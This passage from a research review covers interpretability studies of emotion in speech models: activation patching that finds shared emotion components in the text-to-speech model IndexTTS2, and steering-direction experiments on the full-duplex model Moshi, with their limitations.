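*Tracing a Sparse Emotion-Control Circuit in LLM-Based Text-to-Speech* (Du, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) traces the production of emotion in more detail, but in a text-to-speech model. The model, IndexTTS2, reads a text aloud in the emotion of a reference recording. It converts the recording into a vector and places this vector before the text in its language model's input.

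The researchers had the model speak the same sentence in the same voice, once with a neutral reference and once with an emotional one. They then copied the outputs of selected components from the emotional run into the neutral run and measured how far the model's final internal state moved towards the emotional version. The model has 504 components, each an attention head or a whole feed-forward block, so they are much larger than neurons.

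Du, Shi and colleagues used eight sentences to select about 5% of the components for each emotion, then tested those components on eight more sentences. The selections for anger, happiness and sadness had thirteen components in common. The table shows the share of the shift towards each emotion that different sets of components reproduced.

| Emotion | Components selected | All selected (%) | The 13 shared ones (%) | The remaining ones (%) | Random set as large as the full selection (%) |
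|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 24 | 81.4 | 68.6 | 47.0 | 27.8 |
| Happiness | 23 | 87.6 | 75.3 | 51.1 | 42.1 |
| Sadness | 27 | 73.6 | 58.4 | 43.3 | 34.0 |

The 13 shared components alone produce 79% to 86% of the full selection's effect. The effects of the shared and the remaining components add up to more than that of the full selection, so they must partly overlap. Replacing the selected components' outputs in an emotional run with neutral ones removes 75% to 86% of the shift, which shows that the model normally relies on these components.

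The shared components carry different information for each emotion. When the researchers replaced their outputs with those from a run with a different emotion, such as happy instead of angry, the shift towards the original emotion shrank in 47 of 48 cases. Some of the components may be shared only because they are close to the output. Five of the 13 are the feed-forward blocks in the last five layers, and almost anything that affects the final internal state would have to pass through or around them.

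Copying in the full selection also changed the audio, raising the pitch by 2.77 semitones for anger and 3.57 for happiness, and lowering it by 1.01 for sadness. Angry speech became 3.35 decibels louder and sad speech 3.04 decibels quieter. Pushing the final internal state directly along a single "emotion direction" produced at least as large an internal shift but only 17% to 27% of the change in pitch. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) had reported a similar result in the same synthesiser, where 20 listeners rated steering with a small set of features higher than steering with one overall direction.

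Du, Shi and colleagues used one voice, English text and one reference recording per emotion, so some of the components may reflect those particular recordings. Their only listening test had a single listener, who was one of the researchers.

### Why a model that only speaks is not enough

The 13 components are shared between emotions, but the experiment can't show whether they would also be needed for recognition. IndexTTS2 extracts an emotion from the reference recording but can't answer questions about how someone sounds, so there is no recognition task to test with the components switched off.

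A speech language model would not necessarily develop the same circuit as a synthesiser. A synthesiser is trained only to produce speech, so its training does not favour components that also recognise emotion. A model that learns both tasks might reuse its speech production components for recognition, or develop new ones.

Even in a model that can both recognize and generate emotion, finding that both abilities depend on the same feed-forward block would not show that they use the same neurons. A block contains thousands of neurons, and the two abilities could use different ones.

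### Moshi from the speaking side

In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) studied Moshi, a full-duplex model that can do both recognition and generation. Kuli inserted speech tokens from ESD recordings into Moshi's output, as if the model were speaking them, and read its internal states. A simple classifier identified the emotion from those states with up to 60.7% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing among five options.

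Kuli then calculated the average difference between the states for each emotion and those for neutral speech, and added this difference to Moshi's states while it spoke. This worked well for sadness, which emotion2vec gave an average probability of 0.65, compared with 0.45 for real sad recordings. When Kuli tried to make Moshi sound angry, emotion2vec gave anger a probability of 0.18 and happiness 0.33.

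The directions for anger, happiness and surprise were very similar. When Kuli calculated them from two separate groups of speakers, the anger direction from one group had a cosine similarity of 0.65 with the other group's anger direction and 0.60 with its surprise direction (1 means the same direction). Removing half of what the emotions had in common raised the probability of anger from 0.18 to 0.29, but removing all of it reduced the probability to 0.02. Moshi's output is also a limit, because real angry recordings kept only 40% of their anger score when Moshi re-rendered them. All these scores come from emotion2vec, not from human listeners.

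A classifier can therefore distinguish emotions in Moshi's states that this kind of steering can't make Moshi produce separately. Both results concern speaking, because Kuli read the states while Moshi was producing the recordings. To test hearing as well, Kuli could play the same recordings to Moshi as a user's speech, calculate the emotion directions from its states while it listens, and check whether those directions also change how it speaks.
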